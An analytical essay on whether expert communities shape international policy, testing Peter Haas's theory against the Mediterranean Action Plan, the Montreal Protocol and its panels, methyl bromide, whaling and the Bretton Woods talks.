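Frantzi and Lovett (2008), in *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, tested the theory on the plan's later years. They looked for trends in the monitoring data, read the plan's documents and interviewed 25 scientists and administrators. The data covered 1975 to 1993 and included about 10,000 samples for metals and other trace elements from 812 stations, but 727 of those stations had produced fewer than 25 observations each. The station with the most mercury readings, in Israel, had 98 over six years and showed no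 clear trend. For PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, the best station had 16 observations from three years. Frantzi and Lovett concluded that nobody could tell from these data whether the Mediterranean had become cleaner.

Monitoring remained patchy after that. Only eleven countries signed monitoring agreements for 1999 to 2004. Most of the others ran their own programs but did not report the results to the plan. One person told the researchers that reporting depended less on a country's capacity than on its willingness.

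Governments were much better at producing plans. In 1997 they adopted a program to carry out the land-based protocol, with targets for particular pollutants and a final deadline of 2025. Every country then completed an analysis of its problems, an inventory of its emissions and a national action plan. Since measurements were usually missing, the inventories relied mostly on emission factors, which are standard estimates of how much pollution a given activity releases. Frantzi's thesis treats this as proof that governments could make decisions under the Mediterranean Action Plan without effective monitoring, and as a sign that institutional routine had replaced science as the plan's driving force.

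The people interviewed also complained that the plan had no permanent scientific advisory board, unlike the conventions for the Baltic and the northeast Atlantic. One said that "the gap between scientifically correct and politically acceptable is huge". Scientists still worked for the plan and the ministries, but had no regular way to bring their findings into the plan's decisions.

Frantzi and Lovett concluded that Haas's theory explains how the plan was formed but not how it operates now. They had their own evidence for the second claim, but for the first they mostly accepted Haas's earlier account, since they collected no new evidence on the negotiations of the 1970s. Their conclusion also leaves out the period that mattered most to Haas. He was trying to explain why governments complied in the years after the plan began, when scientists were moving into ministries. Weak links between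 science and policy around 2000 do not show that those links were weak in 1982.

A companion article, Frantzi's *What determines the institutional performance of environmental regimes?*, also describes a regime that succeeded when it was created but performs inadequately today. Opinions on the regime's performance depend heavily on what people want from the plan. In another part of the thesis, Frantzi asked 25 people involved with the plan to sort statements about its effectiveness, and found four outlooks. The most common outlook among the plan's staff considered cooperation between the countries enough to call the plan a success. The independent researchers put more weight on legal compliance and the state of the sea.

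### The regime today and Haas's prediction

The regime has lasted, and it now has seven protocols and 22 parties (21 countries and the European Union). The head of Egypt's environment agency chaired the parties' December 2025 meeting in Cairo, although Egypt had once opposed controls on pollution from land. The parties promised to protect 30% of the sea and phase out harmful single-use plastics by 2030. But Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *24th Meeting of the Contracting Parties to the Barcelona Convention (COP 24)* (2025) also records concern that few countries were submitting their national reports. The parties agreed to let those that had fallen behind cover several two-year periods in one report.

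The French research institute IDDRI (2025) reviewed the plan's first fifty years in a report commissioned by UNEP. It credits the plan with better monitoring and with helping to reduce pollution from land, partly through more wastewater treatment plants. It also finds that implementation of regional agreements is "far from systematic and comprehensive", and blames a lack of political will, instability in some countries, shortages of money and weak enforcement.

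Haas predicted that compliance would fail if the experts lost their consensus or their access to officials. Later events offer some support for his prediction about access. By the early 2000s the experts had no regular channel into the plan's decisions, and reporting was poor, as it still is. IDDRI's list of causes does not include disagreement among scientists, so a loss of consensus does not seem to have been the problem.

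Compliance did not collapse, however, and governments kept writing plans and building treatment works. One reason may be the European Union. Balsiger, Cugusi and VanDeveer write in *Still Saving the Mediterranean* that environmental policy in the region has been an EU priority since the 1990s. EU members have to meet EU standards whatever happens in the Mediterranean plan, and some of Frantzi's interviewees said they had little reason to report the same pollution twice in different formats.

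The theory also has an internal tension, because if experts' views have really passed into laws and routines, compliance should continue for some time after the experts lose influence. To be testable, Haas's prediction would need a time limit and cases in which experts lost their posts for reasons unrelated to pollution, such as a change of government or a general budget cut. A researcher could then compare sewage spending and reporting in those countries with those of their neighbors over the following years.

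## What experts contributed to the ozone treaty

The ozone treaty is a bigger test of Haas's theory than the Mediterranean plan. In 1987 the main industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs before scientists had confirmed that these chemicals were thinning the ozone layer. Haas credits experts who agreed about the danger and worked to convince governments. The political scientist Karen Litfin gives more weight to officials who decided how to present uncertain findings. Other researchers stress commercial interest, especially that of DuPont, the American company that made the most CFCs.

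### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Manufacturers put CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans because these chemicals do not burn and are barely toxic. They are also very stable. The British scientist James Lovelock, who built an instrument sensitive enough to detect them in the atmosphere, assumed that their stability made them harmless. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that it made them a threat to the ozone layer. Almost nothing breaks CFCs down near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a small amount of chlorine can destroy a lot of ozone.

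Molina and Rowland combined known chemistry with measurements made entirely by other researchers, which left plenty of room for dispute. Critics called them scaremongers, according to *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, an obituary of Rowland by the campaign group EIA, and DuPont ran a full-page advertisement on the question in 1975.

Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985. It committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues reported large seasonal losses of ozone over Antarctica, which soon became known as the ozone hole. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It required a 50% cut in five CFCs over about ten years and also covered three halons, which are chemicals for fighting fires. Much of the argument about the treaty turns on the order of events:

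| Date | Science | Governments | DuPont |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | | |
| March 1985 | | Vienna Convention | |
| May 1985 | Farman and colleagues report the ozone hole | | |
| 1986 | NASA and other agencies publish a three-volume assessment | The United States sets out its principles for a protocol | Supports a cap on the growth of CFC emissions |
| September 1987 | | Montreal Protocol | |
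| March 1988 | NASA's Ozone Trends Panel reports | | Supports a complete phaseout |
| 1989 | The treaty's expert panels issue their first reports | Nonbinding declaration in Helsinki | |
| 1990 | | London meeting: phaseout of the five CFCs by 2000 | |
| 1992 | | Copenhagen meeting: phaseout of most CFCs by 1996 | |

### How uncertain the science was in 1987

When diplomats met in Montreal, chemists broadly agreed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone, but they did not know how much it was destroying. Nobody had reliably traced the Antarctic hole to CFCs or established that ozone was declining worldwide. Parson (1997), in *International Environmental Negotiations*, notes that scientists took ten years to settle the question of worldwide decline, finishing only in 1988.

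Scientific opinion had also shifted several times, according to Maureen Christie, who has studied the history of ozone research. Scientists first thought CFCs were among the safest chemicals available. They then took the 1974 warning very seriously, but ozone measurements did not clearly show the predicted losses. Firm agreement on a phaseout came only at the end. Some people with relevant training were even slower to agree. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and refrigeration engineers, resisted controls for more than a decade and kept casting doubt on the science after DuPont had accepted it.

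Forecasts depended on economics as well as chemistry. In one set of projections that Haas cites, the predicted harm to public health was 90% greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5% a year than if they grew by 1.2%. The chemistry was also hard to model. At least 192 chemical reactions and 48 processes driven by light take place in the stratosphere, and most models included no more than about 150 of them.

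The evidence improved soon after the signing. In October 1987 the Harvard scientist Michael McElroy told the US Senate that there was no longer any reason to doubt that industrial chlorine was largely responsible for the changes over Antarctica. In hindsight, it is easy to date this certainty a few years too early. Pielke argues in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges* that a reference work for American judges makes this mistake when it presents settled science as the reason governments acted.

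### Persuasion, posts and the largest producer

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas describes an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers. He interviewed more than 35 people in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters, and used files from UNEP and the US State Department.

In Haas's account, members of the community collected research, passed it on to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both to work out policies. They persuaded individual officials and gained control of some of the channels governments used to make decisions, a form of the bureaucratic consolidation seen in the Mediterranean. Haas believes this affected how soon controls came and how strict they were.

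Luck helped at least one member of the epistemic community gain influence. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, became the main mediator in the talks when two factions were deadlocked and the chair suddenly had to leave a meeting. He kept the role for several years, according to a study by Szell that Parson reviews.

The experts could influence the treaty without convincing every government. Haas thinks their most important success was influencing the United States and DuPont, because this changed the situation for everyone else. Once DuPont, the largest CFC producer, accepted controls, the industry could no longer unite against them. Governments that wanted to protect their own CFC producers had to consider what the American government might do if the talks failed. Senator John Chafee had introduced bills on the subject, and when he asked Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator,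 whether they had helped negotiate a strong treaty, Benedick said yes.

This makes Haas's explanation hard to separate from one based on power. The French company Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, and France and Britain were the most reluctant of the European producing countries. If they agreed because of American pressure, the experts contributed by giving the United States a reason to apply it. A researcher would need to show that American officials changed their position after dealing with the experts and before industry changed its own. The dates do not show this, because DuPont and the US government both changed their positions in 1986.

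Procedure also affected the European Community's position. A committee of the past, present and future chairs of its environment ministers first worked out the Community's position. Haas notes that this committee could support stricter controls while Britain was not on it, although Britain could still block a decision in the full group. Seats on the committee rotated, so neither scientific agreement nor commercial interest explains who held them.

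### Who employed the experts

UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a teaching chart based on Haas's work, names 14 members and gives their affiliations:

| Employer | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and public research bodies | 6 | Lee Thomas (US Environmental Protection Agency, EPA); John Negroponte and Richard Benedick (US State Department); Richard Stolarski and Robert Watson (NASA); Joseph Farman (British Antarctic Survey) |
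| United Nations | 2 | Mostafa Tolba and Peter Usher (UNEP) |
| Universities and research institutes | 6 | Ralph Cicerone (Michigan); Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina (California, Irvine); Michael McElroy and Steve Wofsy (Harvard); Paul Crutzen (Max Planck Institute for Chemistry) |

This mix fits Haas's description of scientists and policymakers, and his article cites several of the people listed. But the chart is not a full list of members. It mentions EPA officials without naming them and includes nobody from industry, although Haas mentions corporate scientists in the ozone case. Mack McFarland, DuPont's principal science adviser on CFCs, appears in Haas's notes but not on the chart. The totals are therefore a rough guide to the community, too incomplete to calculate precise percentages from.

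Eight of the 14 experts worked for a government or the UN, so public employment did not keep people out of this community. The state probably played a larger role than this count shows, since university scientists can also depend on public money. NASA's (2023) history of its ozone work describes how legislation gave the agency the authority and resources for a research program.

The list also raises two problems for Haas. First, ten of the 14 worked in the United States, so the community was less transnational than its members' reputations might suggest, and its influence is hard to distinguish from American influence. Second, Thomas ran the EPA, and Negroponte and Benedick were senior diplomats. If the officials who made American policy were members, the community influenced that policy almost by definition. Haas's claim is stronger if the scientists came first and the officials joined them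 after being persuaded. To check this, a researcher would have to find out when each official was persuaded.

### Litfin and the framing of uncertain findings

Litfin set out to test Haas's theory on the ozone negotiations. As Parson explains in his review of her 1994 book, *Ozone Discourses*, she found her evidence did not support the simple version, in which experts first agree and then bring governments together. Scientific findings could make a policy seem legitimate, she argues, but only after someone had explained what they meant for policy. Several interpretations were possible, and they suited different interests.

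Most of the people who explained the research were what Litfin calls "knowledge brokers", low-level officials with enough technical training to follow it. They turned results into arguments that negotiators could use, and their choices reflected political aims.

Her main example dates from 1986, when the discussion turned to what would happen if CFC production kept growing for decades. With that growth, the chemistry pointed to serious ozone losses, though someone who looked only at current emissions could argue that there was time to wait. The projections that Haas cites depended heavily on the assumed growth rate, but atmospheric chemists had no special knowledge of how many refrigerators people would buy.

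Context then influenced which interpretation of the models prevailed. The negotiators said they were disregarding the Antarctic ozone hole because nobody had reliably attributed it to CFCs, but Litfin thinks the hole was crucial. News of it made a reassuring interpretation of the models harder to defend.

After 1987 the brokers' work changed again as governments began to compare policies by chlorine loading, the amount of chlorine each policy would leave in the stratosphere. Experts agreed more closely about chlorine than about the ozone loss it would cause, so this measure let negotiators avoid part of the scientific dispute.

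Haas and Litfin may be describing some of the same people. The unnamed EPA officials on the UCLouvain chart came from the agency's offices for air programs and international activities, where one would expect to find knowledge brokers. Haas would say such officials brought an expert consensus into government, while Litfin would say they selected from findings that allowed more than one conclusion.

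The evidence would favor Litfin if governments changed policy when the framing changed, without any new agreement among scientists. It would favor Haas if governments with opposing interests drew the same conclusion from the same findings. The change in 1986 seems to support Litfin, but scientific agreement may also have grown that year, when the large assessment by NASA and other agencies appeared. If the ozone hole affected the talks, it is better evidence for Litfin, because scientists had not yet agreed on its cause.

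Parson admires Litfin's detailed research but points out that, as she acknowledges, her method does not allow her to test rival explanations. He also questions her remark that agreement on the facts almost inevitably makes agreement on policy more likely. Governments that disagree about the future can sometimes make a contingent agreement, in which cuts begin only if ozone falls by a stated amount. A government that expects no loss can sign because it expects never to have to make the cuts. Negotiators considered such an agreement in the early 1980s, but they would also have had to agree on when the loss had occurred, which took scientists ten years.

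### What DuPont stood to gain

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont's economic interests, along with the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home, shaped the treaty. CFCs were becoming less profitable. International controls promised a market for substitutes that only a few large companies could make, and would also bind DuPont's foreign competitors.

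Robert Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, looks mainly at the years after 1987, when governments turned a 50% cut into a phaseout. He argues that companies had "technological power" because their decisions about research and investment determined what governments thought was possible. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves. DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, revived the program in 1986, and committed more than $45 million in 1989 alone.

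Falkner and Haas disagree about why DuPont backed a complete end to CFC production in March 1988, shortly after NASA's Ozone Trends Panel reported on March 15. DuPont's managers later said that the growing scientific evidence had persuaded them, which fits Haas's theory. Falkner replies that the report did not require any particular policy. Most companies that used CFCs had access to the same report but kept defending the 1987 limits. CFCs provided only 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could afford to give them up and gain a say in how the phaseout would work.

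This comparison with the CFC users is Falkner's best argument, because it holds the science constant while commercial interests vary. But science is still part of the explanation, since DuPont was interested in substitutes before March 1988 and supported a phaseout only after the report. It seems likely that the report changed what DuPont expected governments to do, and that the company's commercial position made it readier than others to act on that expectation.

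If commercial interest is the better explanation, companies should have moved faster the more easily they could replace CFCs, whatever their access to research, and on the whole they did. Electronics firms used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, but this was a small part of the value of their products, and they soon found other methods. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners, who had close ties to the chemical companies, waited for a substitute, and their use of ozone-depleting substances rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990.

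The same pattern appeared between governments. DuPont invested in HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do, while the British company ICI moved faster to HFCs, which contain no chlorine. By the early 1990s the United States, which had led the campaign against CFCs, was arguing that HCFCs should be allowed for longer, while most European governments wanted them phased out sooner. We would not predict that reversal from the governments' shared knowledge alone.

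Falkner does not claim that business controlled the outcome. The CFC producers had fought regulation for more than ten years and lost a profitable market, and companies often wanted different things. In 1993, DuPont was planning to stop making CFCs in 1994, but American carmakers warned that 140 million cars still needed them for air conditioning. The US government then asked DuPont to continue production for another year.

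### The treaty's expert panels

Parson concluded in 1997 that formal assessments, the official reports in which experts review existing knowledge for governments, deserved much closer study. He wanted researchers to trace how scientific and political agreement formed together, without assuming which came first. His later book on the ozone regime, which includes the chapter *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), argues that authoritative assessments limited what negotiators could credibly claim. Negotiators could easily answer one scientist's warning by citing another's doubts, but a joint report by most of the leading specialists was harder to answer this way.

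If Parson is right, the same findings should have had more effect after a joint report than before it, even in countries where no member of Haas's community held a post. Haas's explanation would be better supported if governments with well-placed experts acted first and the rest ignored the reports. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice because the same people were involved in both the community and the reports. Watson, for example, is on the UCLouvain chart and was the first author of NASA's 1988 assessment.

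The treaty now has three panels, which cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The science panel produces a full assessment every four years. Governments say what they need to know, and scientists then draft the chapters, send them to outside reviewers and meet to agree on a summary. They discussed the latest summary in Geneva in July 2026. Two of the four people leading the latest assessment work for American agencies, NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and two for universities in Britain and Rwanda, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

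The technology panel includes experts from the industries that the treaty regulates. They are supposed to serve as individuals and not speak for any employer or government. The panel's founding co-chair, Stephen Andersen, was also a senior manager at the EPA at the time, according to a biographical note in an article by Andersen and Sherman.

Governments need industry experts because companies know most about what can replace a chemical and how soon. In 1989 the panel reported that countries could cut their use of the five CFCs by more than 95% by 2000, and a year later governments agreed to end their use by that date. Falkner cautions that the major producers had already committed to a phaseout, so the report partly confirmed what the producers knew.

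The arrangement also gives industry experts influence over what counts as feasible. In 1995 the panel advised that ending HCFC use by 2015 was technically possible but would cost too much, because existing equipment would last much longer. Governments chose 2020, with ten more years for servicing old equipment. Environmental groups objected that the later date reflected the industry's needs. The panel may have been right about the costs, but outsiders would have had trouble checking.

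The science panel is better able to challenge governments because it can compare their reports with measurements of the air. Governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 discussed a gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they asked the panel for further analysis but failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

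### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a pesticide gas that farmers have used mainly to treat soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes. It releases bromine, which destroys ozone. In 1992 the treaty's experts produced a special report on the science, technology and economics of methyl bromide, and governments brought the gas under the treaty in Copenhagen that year. They later agreed that industrialized countries would stop using it by 2005.

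The agreement allowed exemptions for "critical uses" of methyl bromide. A country could ask for one if growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative and losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market. For CFCs, the test had been whether a use was essential to health, safety or the functioning of society. The new test gave much more weight to the income of particular growers. For 2005, the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption.

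A specialist committee of the technology panel reviewed the requests. Its members could judge whether an alternative killed pests in general, but growers argued from their own soils, climates and costs, which the committee could not easily examine. DuPuis and Gareau (2008), in *Neoliberal Knowledge*, see this as part of a wider change in which the claims of private interests and local voices gained legitimacy and technical expertise lost it. Growers know things about their land that a panel does not, but they also have a reason to overstate the cost of change.

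The methyl bromide case supports Falkner more than Haas. The treaty and its system of panels were much the same as for CFCs, but American growers gained nothing from a ban, and no company was in DuPont's position. However, the science of methyl bromide was also less certain, so commercial resistance and scientific doubt could each have weakened the experts' influence.

### The recovery of the ozone layer

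Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency that sponsors the assessments with UNEP, reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole.

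The 2022 assessment, the latest complete one, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. Scientists have issued the executive summary of the 2026 assessment, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, who led NASA's ozone research for many years, estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their peak.

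NOAA's scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century, but it may take longer than the 2022 dates. Factories still make some ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock, or raw material for other products, and some of these chemicals escape. According to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), these emissions and space debris could delay full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

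## When governments follow expert advice and when they do not

In both the Mediterranean plan and the ozone treaty, governments eventually did much of what the experts wanted. Dunlop regards Haas's cases as extreme examples that show the most influence experts can have. Experts often have much less influence, and researchers have tried to find out why. Anthony Zito, who studied the European Union's policy on acid rain, collected the answers other scholars had given by 2001, and Cross condensed them into a table of twelve conditions.

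### Six conditions for influence

Most of the twelve conditions come down to six:

| Condition | Why it should help | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty or crisis | Officials do not know what a policy would do, or are unhappy with past policies | Studies of single policies or countries, such as British economic policy |
| Access to decision makers | Advice reaches the people who can act on it | Comparison of Mediterranean countries; single case of trade in services |
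| Early involvement | Experts help set the terms of the debate | Comparison of national responses to the Convention on Biological Diversity; single case of acid rain |
| Weak rivals | Competing groups are less united or less sure of their aims | A general framework for analyzing EU decisions |
| Measurable data | Respected figures leave less room for dispute | Borrowed from the theory of advocacy coalitions |
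| Fit with existing norms | The advice requires less disruption | Single case of British policy on coastal waters, 1955 to 1995 |

Of the explanations for why governments follow expert advice, only experts' access to government and their early involvement are supported by comparisons between countries. Haas's work on the Mediterranean is good evidence about access, because experts were more established inside some governments than others, but it reveals little about the effect of uncertainty, because officials in all these countries understood the sea about equally badly.

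Zito deliberately chose the European Union as an easy test of expert influence because it gives experts many places to present an idea, though it also gives opponents many chances to stop one. He concluded that experts there are most likely to succeed early, when nobody knows what a change would cost, existing policy is unclear and a crisis has unsettled officials. These circumstances tend to occur together, so one case cannot show which of them matters.

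Some of the proposed conditions for expert influence conflict. Radaelli argued that experts have more influence on uncertain issues that are politically prominent, whereas John Peterson and Elizabeth Bomberg expected them to have more in the technical stages of decision-making, away from broader political arguments. Both could be right if prominence makes governments listen to experts and obscurity makes the advice easier to accept, but then neither condition alone would predict much.

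Requiring advice to fit existing norms is odd in a theory about how experts change minds. Governments will often follow experts who offer only advice that officials already like, but those experts will change very little.

### Do experts need a crisis?

Haas believed that politicians look for new ideas only after a crisis. In the 1992 special issue, he gave two reasons why a shock makes them more receptive. Leaders normally judge a proposal partly by whether it will help them stay in office and please their allies, but after a shock they may not know who their allies are or what would keep them in power. Standard procedures may also stop working, so officials cannot repeat what they did last time. Experts sometimes cause the shock themselves, when a finding reaches the news and alarms the public and officials at the same time.

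Cross replies that uncertainty is normal. Governments deal with pandemics, piracy and climate change for years without knowing what will work, and experts advise them throughout. She accepts that officials may be more likely to call on experts after a crisis, but not that they are more likely to follow the advice. Officials also tend to listen to people they already know, so a group may need to have gained their attention before the crisis. On this view, much of experts' influence consists of small changes that researchers miss if they study only turning points.

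Haas and Cross partly agree, because Haas also thought that growing technical complexity leads officials to seek advice. Researchers could test the remaining disagreement by recording separately how often officials consult experts and how often they adopt the advice. Both figures should rise after a crisis if Haas is right, but only the first if Cross is right. Researchers would have to define a crisis in advance, since people often apply the label afterwards and may do so more readily when policy has changed. If uncertainty is everywhere, as Cross argues, it cannot explain why experts succeed on one issue and fail on another.

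### Whale scientists and their rivals

Whaling is a useful test because scientists gained and then lost influence within a single organization, the International Whaling Commission. *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling* (Peterson, 1992) describes three groups that competed to influence governments: managers of the whaling industry, environmentalists, and cetologists, the scientists who study whales. The cetologists shaped particular decisions only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Industry managers had more influence before then, and environmentalists had more afterwards.

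In the early years of the International Whaling Commission, cetologists had access to decision-making but little data. Two of them, Remington Kellogg and J. L. McHugh, represented the United States on the commission for most of the period from 1949 to 1970. But John Gulland, a senior fisheries scientist whom Peterson quotes, said that almost nobody was doing quantitative research on whale stocks in 1955, and that the scientists at the commission's meetings had little or no training in it. The commission set a single quota in a common unit that covered several species, so whalers could keep hunting a species after it had become scarce. Its scientists repeatedly asked for a separate quota for each species, but the whaling countries refused.

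Data on whale populations improved in the 1960s. Fumitaka Wakamatsu traces the history of one important source, the waxy plug in a baleen whale's ear, which has layers like tree rings. From the early 1960s, scientists used these layers to work out the ages of caught whales, and then to calculate the biological rates they needed for population estimates. Japanese cetologists gathered the plugs by working with whalers, so the research depended partly on the industry it was meant to restrain.

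*Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) identifies better scientific advice as an important reason why the commission gradually turned toward conservation. In 1974 the commission adopted stricter procedures for managing whale stocks. The science kept improving, but governments paid less attention to it as the environmental movement gained strength and the dispute became one about values. Population estimates that help governments set quotas cannot settle whether people should kill whales at all. In 1982 the commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling.

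Good data and access were therefore not enough to make governments follow the scientists' advice. The strength of the scientists' rivals fits the history better. Environmentalists had little public support in the 1950s, when the US Air Force helped Iceland find and kill schools of killer whales. The whaling industry's position weakened later, as whale oil prices fell and several species became severely depleted. But this makes the scientists' brief success harder to explain, because it came when their data were improving and the industry had less left to defend.

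American power also mattered. Peterson considers US efforts to make other countries comply central to the outcomes of the 1974 and 1982 decisions. In 1985 and 1986, for example, the United States cut Soviet fishing quotas under a law penalizing countries that undermined the commission's rules.

Peterson also credits the cetologists with a more lasting influence. In the 1940s and 1950s they helped block the policies most favorable to whalers, and in later years they helped block the most protective ones. This supports Cross's view that experts can matter between turning points. Such influence is difficult to prove, however, because a researcher has to show that governments would have chosen different policies without the experts.

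### Why economists succeeded on money but not on trade

Ikenberry (1992), in *A World Economy Restored*, studied how Britain and the United States reached the Bretton Woods agreement of 1944, which set postwar rules for currencies and international payments. The two governments first tried and failed to agree on trade. The US State Department wanted free trade without discrimination, while the British government wanted to protect employment and was reluctant to give up imperial preference, under which countries in the empire gave one another better trading terms.

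Treasury officials in both countries then moved the talks to money. Monetary questions were less contentious, and many politicians could not easily tell what they stood to gain or lose. This gave the economists unusual freedom. They were led by John Maynard Keynes in Britain and Harry Dexter White in the United States, and they agreed on three main points:

- Currencies should be stable and convertible, and governments should change exchange rates only under international rules.
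- An international fund should give governments short-term help, so that they would not have to respond to a deficit by shrinking their economies.
- Governments should manage the open world economy in a way that allowed them to pursue full employment at home.

The British and American economists disagreed about how generous the fund should be and how much of the adjustment creditor countries should bear. Ikenberry attributes this to the two countries' different circumstances, not to professional judgment. Britain expected to need help and the United States expected to provide it, so the experts were most divided where agreement would cost one side money.

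In Ikenberry's account, the monetary plan succeeded because it gave politicians a middle ground between free trade and state planning, which supporters of each could join a coalition to back. American power explains why the postwar economy was open, but several kinds of open economy would have suited the United States, and the economists helped determine which one emerged.

Comparing the trade and monetary talks is more informative than looking at the monetary agreement alone. The same two governments took part in both, faced the same war and uncertainty about the future, and had economists available on both subjects. Politicians had fewer firm positions on money than on trade, and only the monetary talks succeeded.

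Ikenberry also suggests comparing the 1944 settlement with the one that followed the First World War. Keynes worked for the British Treasury on both occasions, but in 1919 he resigned over the peace terms and attacked them in a book. Since he had access to government both times, access cannot explain why he had more influence in 1944. But economic thinking, public expectations and America's willingness to lead had all changed by then, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

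### How services became a trade issue

Governments did not discuss banking, insurance and other services as a form of trade until experts gave them a way to do so, according to Cross's summary of a study by Drake and Nicolaïdis. The experts argued that services belonged in trade talks and that opening these markets would benefit the public. Governments then took up the subject in the Uruguay Round, the world trade negotiations that began in 1986. The experts' influence declined once they had convinced governments.

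This is good evidence that experts can matter early, when officials have no settled view and few opponents have organized. It also suggests why their influence may not last. After governments accepted that services were a form of trade, they still had to decide which industries each country would open, and companies and ministries knew their interests on that question. The network included industry specialists, and some of their employers probably stood to gain, so commercial pressure may also explain part of its early success.

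Cross doubts that influence must decline in this way. She expects a cohesive group to last and move on to new issues. Dunlop adds that experts who are no longer visible can return when officials evaluate a policy, and that their ideas can keep shaping decisions after they have left. Drake and Nicolaïdis published their study in 1992, two years before governments signed the General Agreement on Trade in Services, so they could not examine what happened to the experts once the rules were in place.

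### Access, basic questions and bargaining

David Toke objected that scholars assume experts have easy access to decision-makers, when other groups compete for their attention and may be more convincing. He also thought governments might know more than outside experts about how to get through a crisis. Cross answers that experts inside governments already have access, and that officials who are better at writing policy can still draw on expert knowledge. This answer does not address competition from other groups. Kellogg, for example, sat on the whaling commission for almost two decades while the industry had more influence.

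Ronald Krebs granted that experts might dominate decisions on technical matters, such as the consequences of pollution, but doubted that leaders rely on them for basic questions of international relations. On those questions, he wrote, persuasion is "a rare and contingent outcome". The whaling and monetary cases fit this view fairly well, since the whale scientists lost influence when the argument turned to values, and the economists made progress only after the talks moved away from trade.

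In reply, Cross points to UN development experts, who work with governments on poverty and public administration, but this does not show that they change governments' minds. Her research on European military officers is more relevant. When their governments send firm instructions that go against an existing consensus, senior officers sometimes skip the meeting and have their deputies read the instructions out. Loyalty to the group evidently affects how they handle security questions, although these officers come from friendly states. Arms control during the Cold War is a harder test, because the experts' governments were adversaries.

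Whether a question counts as technical or basic can also change. Trade in services became a major subject of negotiation partly because experts presented it as one, and the treasury officials of the 1940s chose to start with the part of the postwar economy that looked most technical. Experts may gain more by influencing how governments classify a problem than by advising on it later.

Krebs also asked whether experts might be advancing their own careers or reflecting their country's culture and strategic interests. The dispute over the size of the postwar fund gives the second possibility some support, since it arose from the two countries' different circumstances. But Ikenberry found that the economists' disagreements did not always follow national lines.

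Sebenius argues that experts gain influence by building a winning coalition, which may require concessions and politically skilled allies. Haas's theory allows for this, since he listed coalition-building among the things experts do. But if concessions account for the result, the experts' knowledge explains less of it than he supposed.

White seems to have expected both persuasion and bargaining. According to a British official who spoke to him in July 1942, White saw no need for the experts to bargain, because the major countries had the same long-term interests. He was fairly hopeful about influencing the two administrations but less so about Congress, where he thought the chances would be better during the war than after it. To tell persuasion from bargaining, a researcher could look at what each supporter received. A persuaded official should keep supporting a policy without getting anything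 in return, whereas a partner in a deal is likely to withdraw if the other side stops delivering.

### The selection problem

Governments choose many of their own advisers and may choose people who already agree with them. Haas accepted that officials sometimes seek advice to justify a policy they want for political reasons, and can then blame the experts if it goes wrong. He added that experts called in for this purpose sometimes lead officials toward goals the officials did not have at the start.

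In the monetary case, the advisers agreed partly because of how they were chosen. Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury secretary, disliked bankers and recruited specialists who favored the economic planning of the New Deal, President Roosevelt's reform program. Bankers and others who preferred more conventional arrangements, such as agreements tied to gold, had little influence. John Williams, an economist with a more conventional plan, joined one of the main planning groups but soon dropped out, perhaps because he disagreed with the other members.

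Ikenberry acknowledged that his argument would be undermined if political leaders already had well-developed plans and merely hired like-minded experts to refine them, or if they would have reached roughly the same settlement without the experts. In Ikenberry's favor, Morgenthau was not a Keynesian, so he cannot have chosen these economists because he shared all their views.

Scholars tend to study expert groups that succeeded. Suppose a hundred expert groups have good access to ministers and only ten get the policy they want. A researcher who studies only those ten will find good access every time and may conclude that access leads to success, although ninety groups with the same access failed. To measure the effect of access, the researcher also needs to study the failures and some groups that had no access.

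The choice of subject can mislead in the same way. Dunlop finds that environmental cases are by far the most common in this literature. Cross's table includes the condition that experts do better on natural systems than on social ones, but scholars could easily get that impression if they mostly studied successful environmental agreements.

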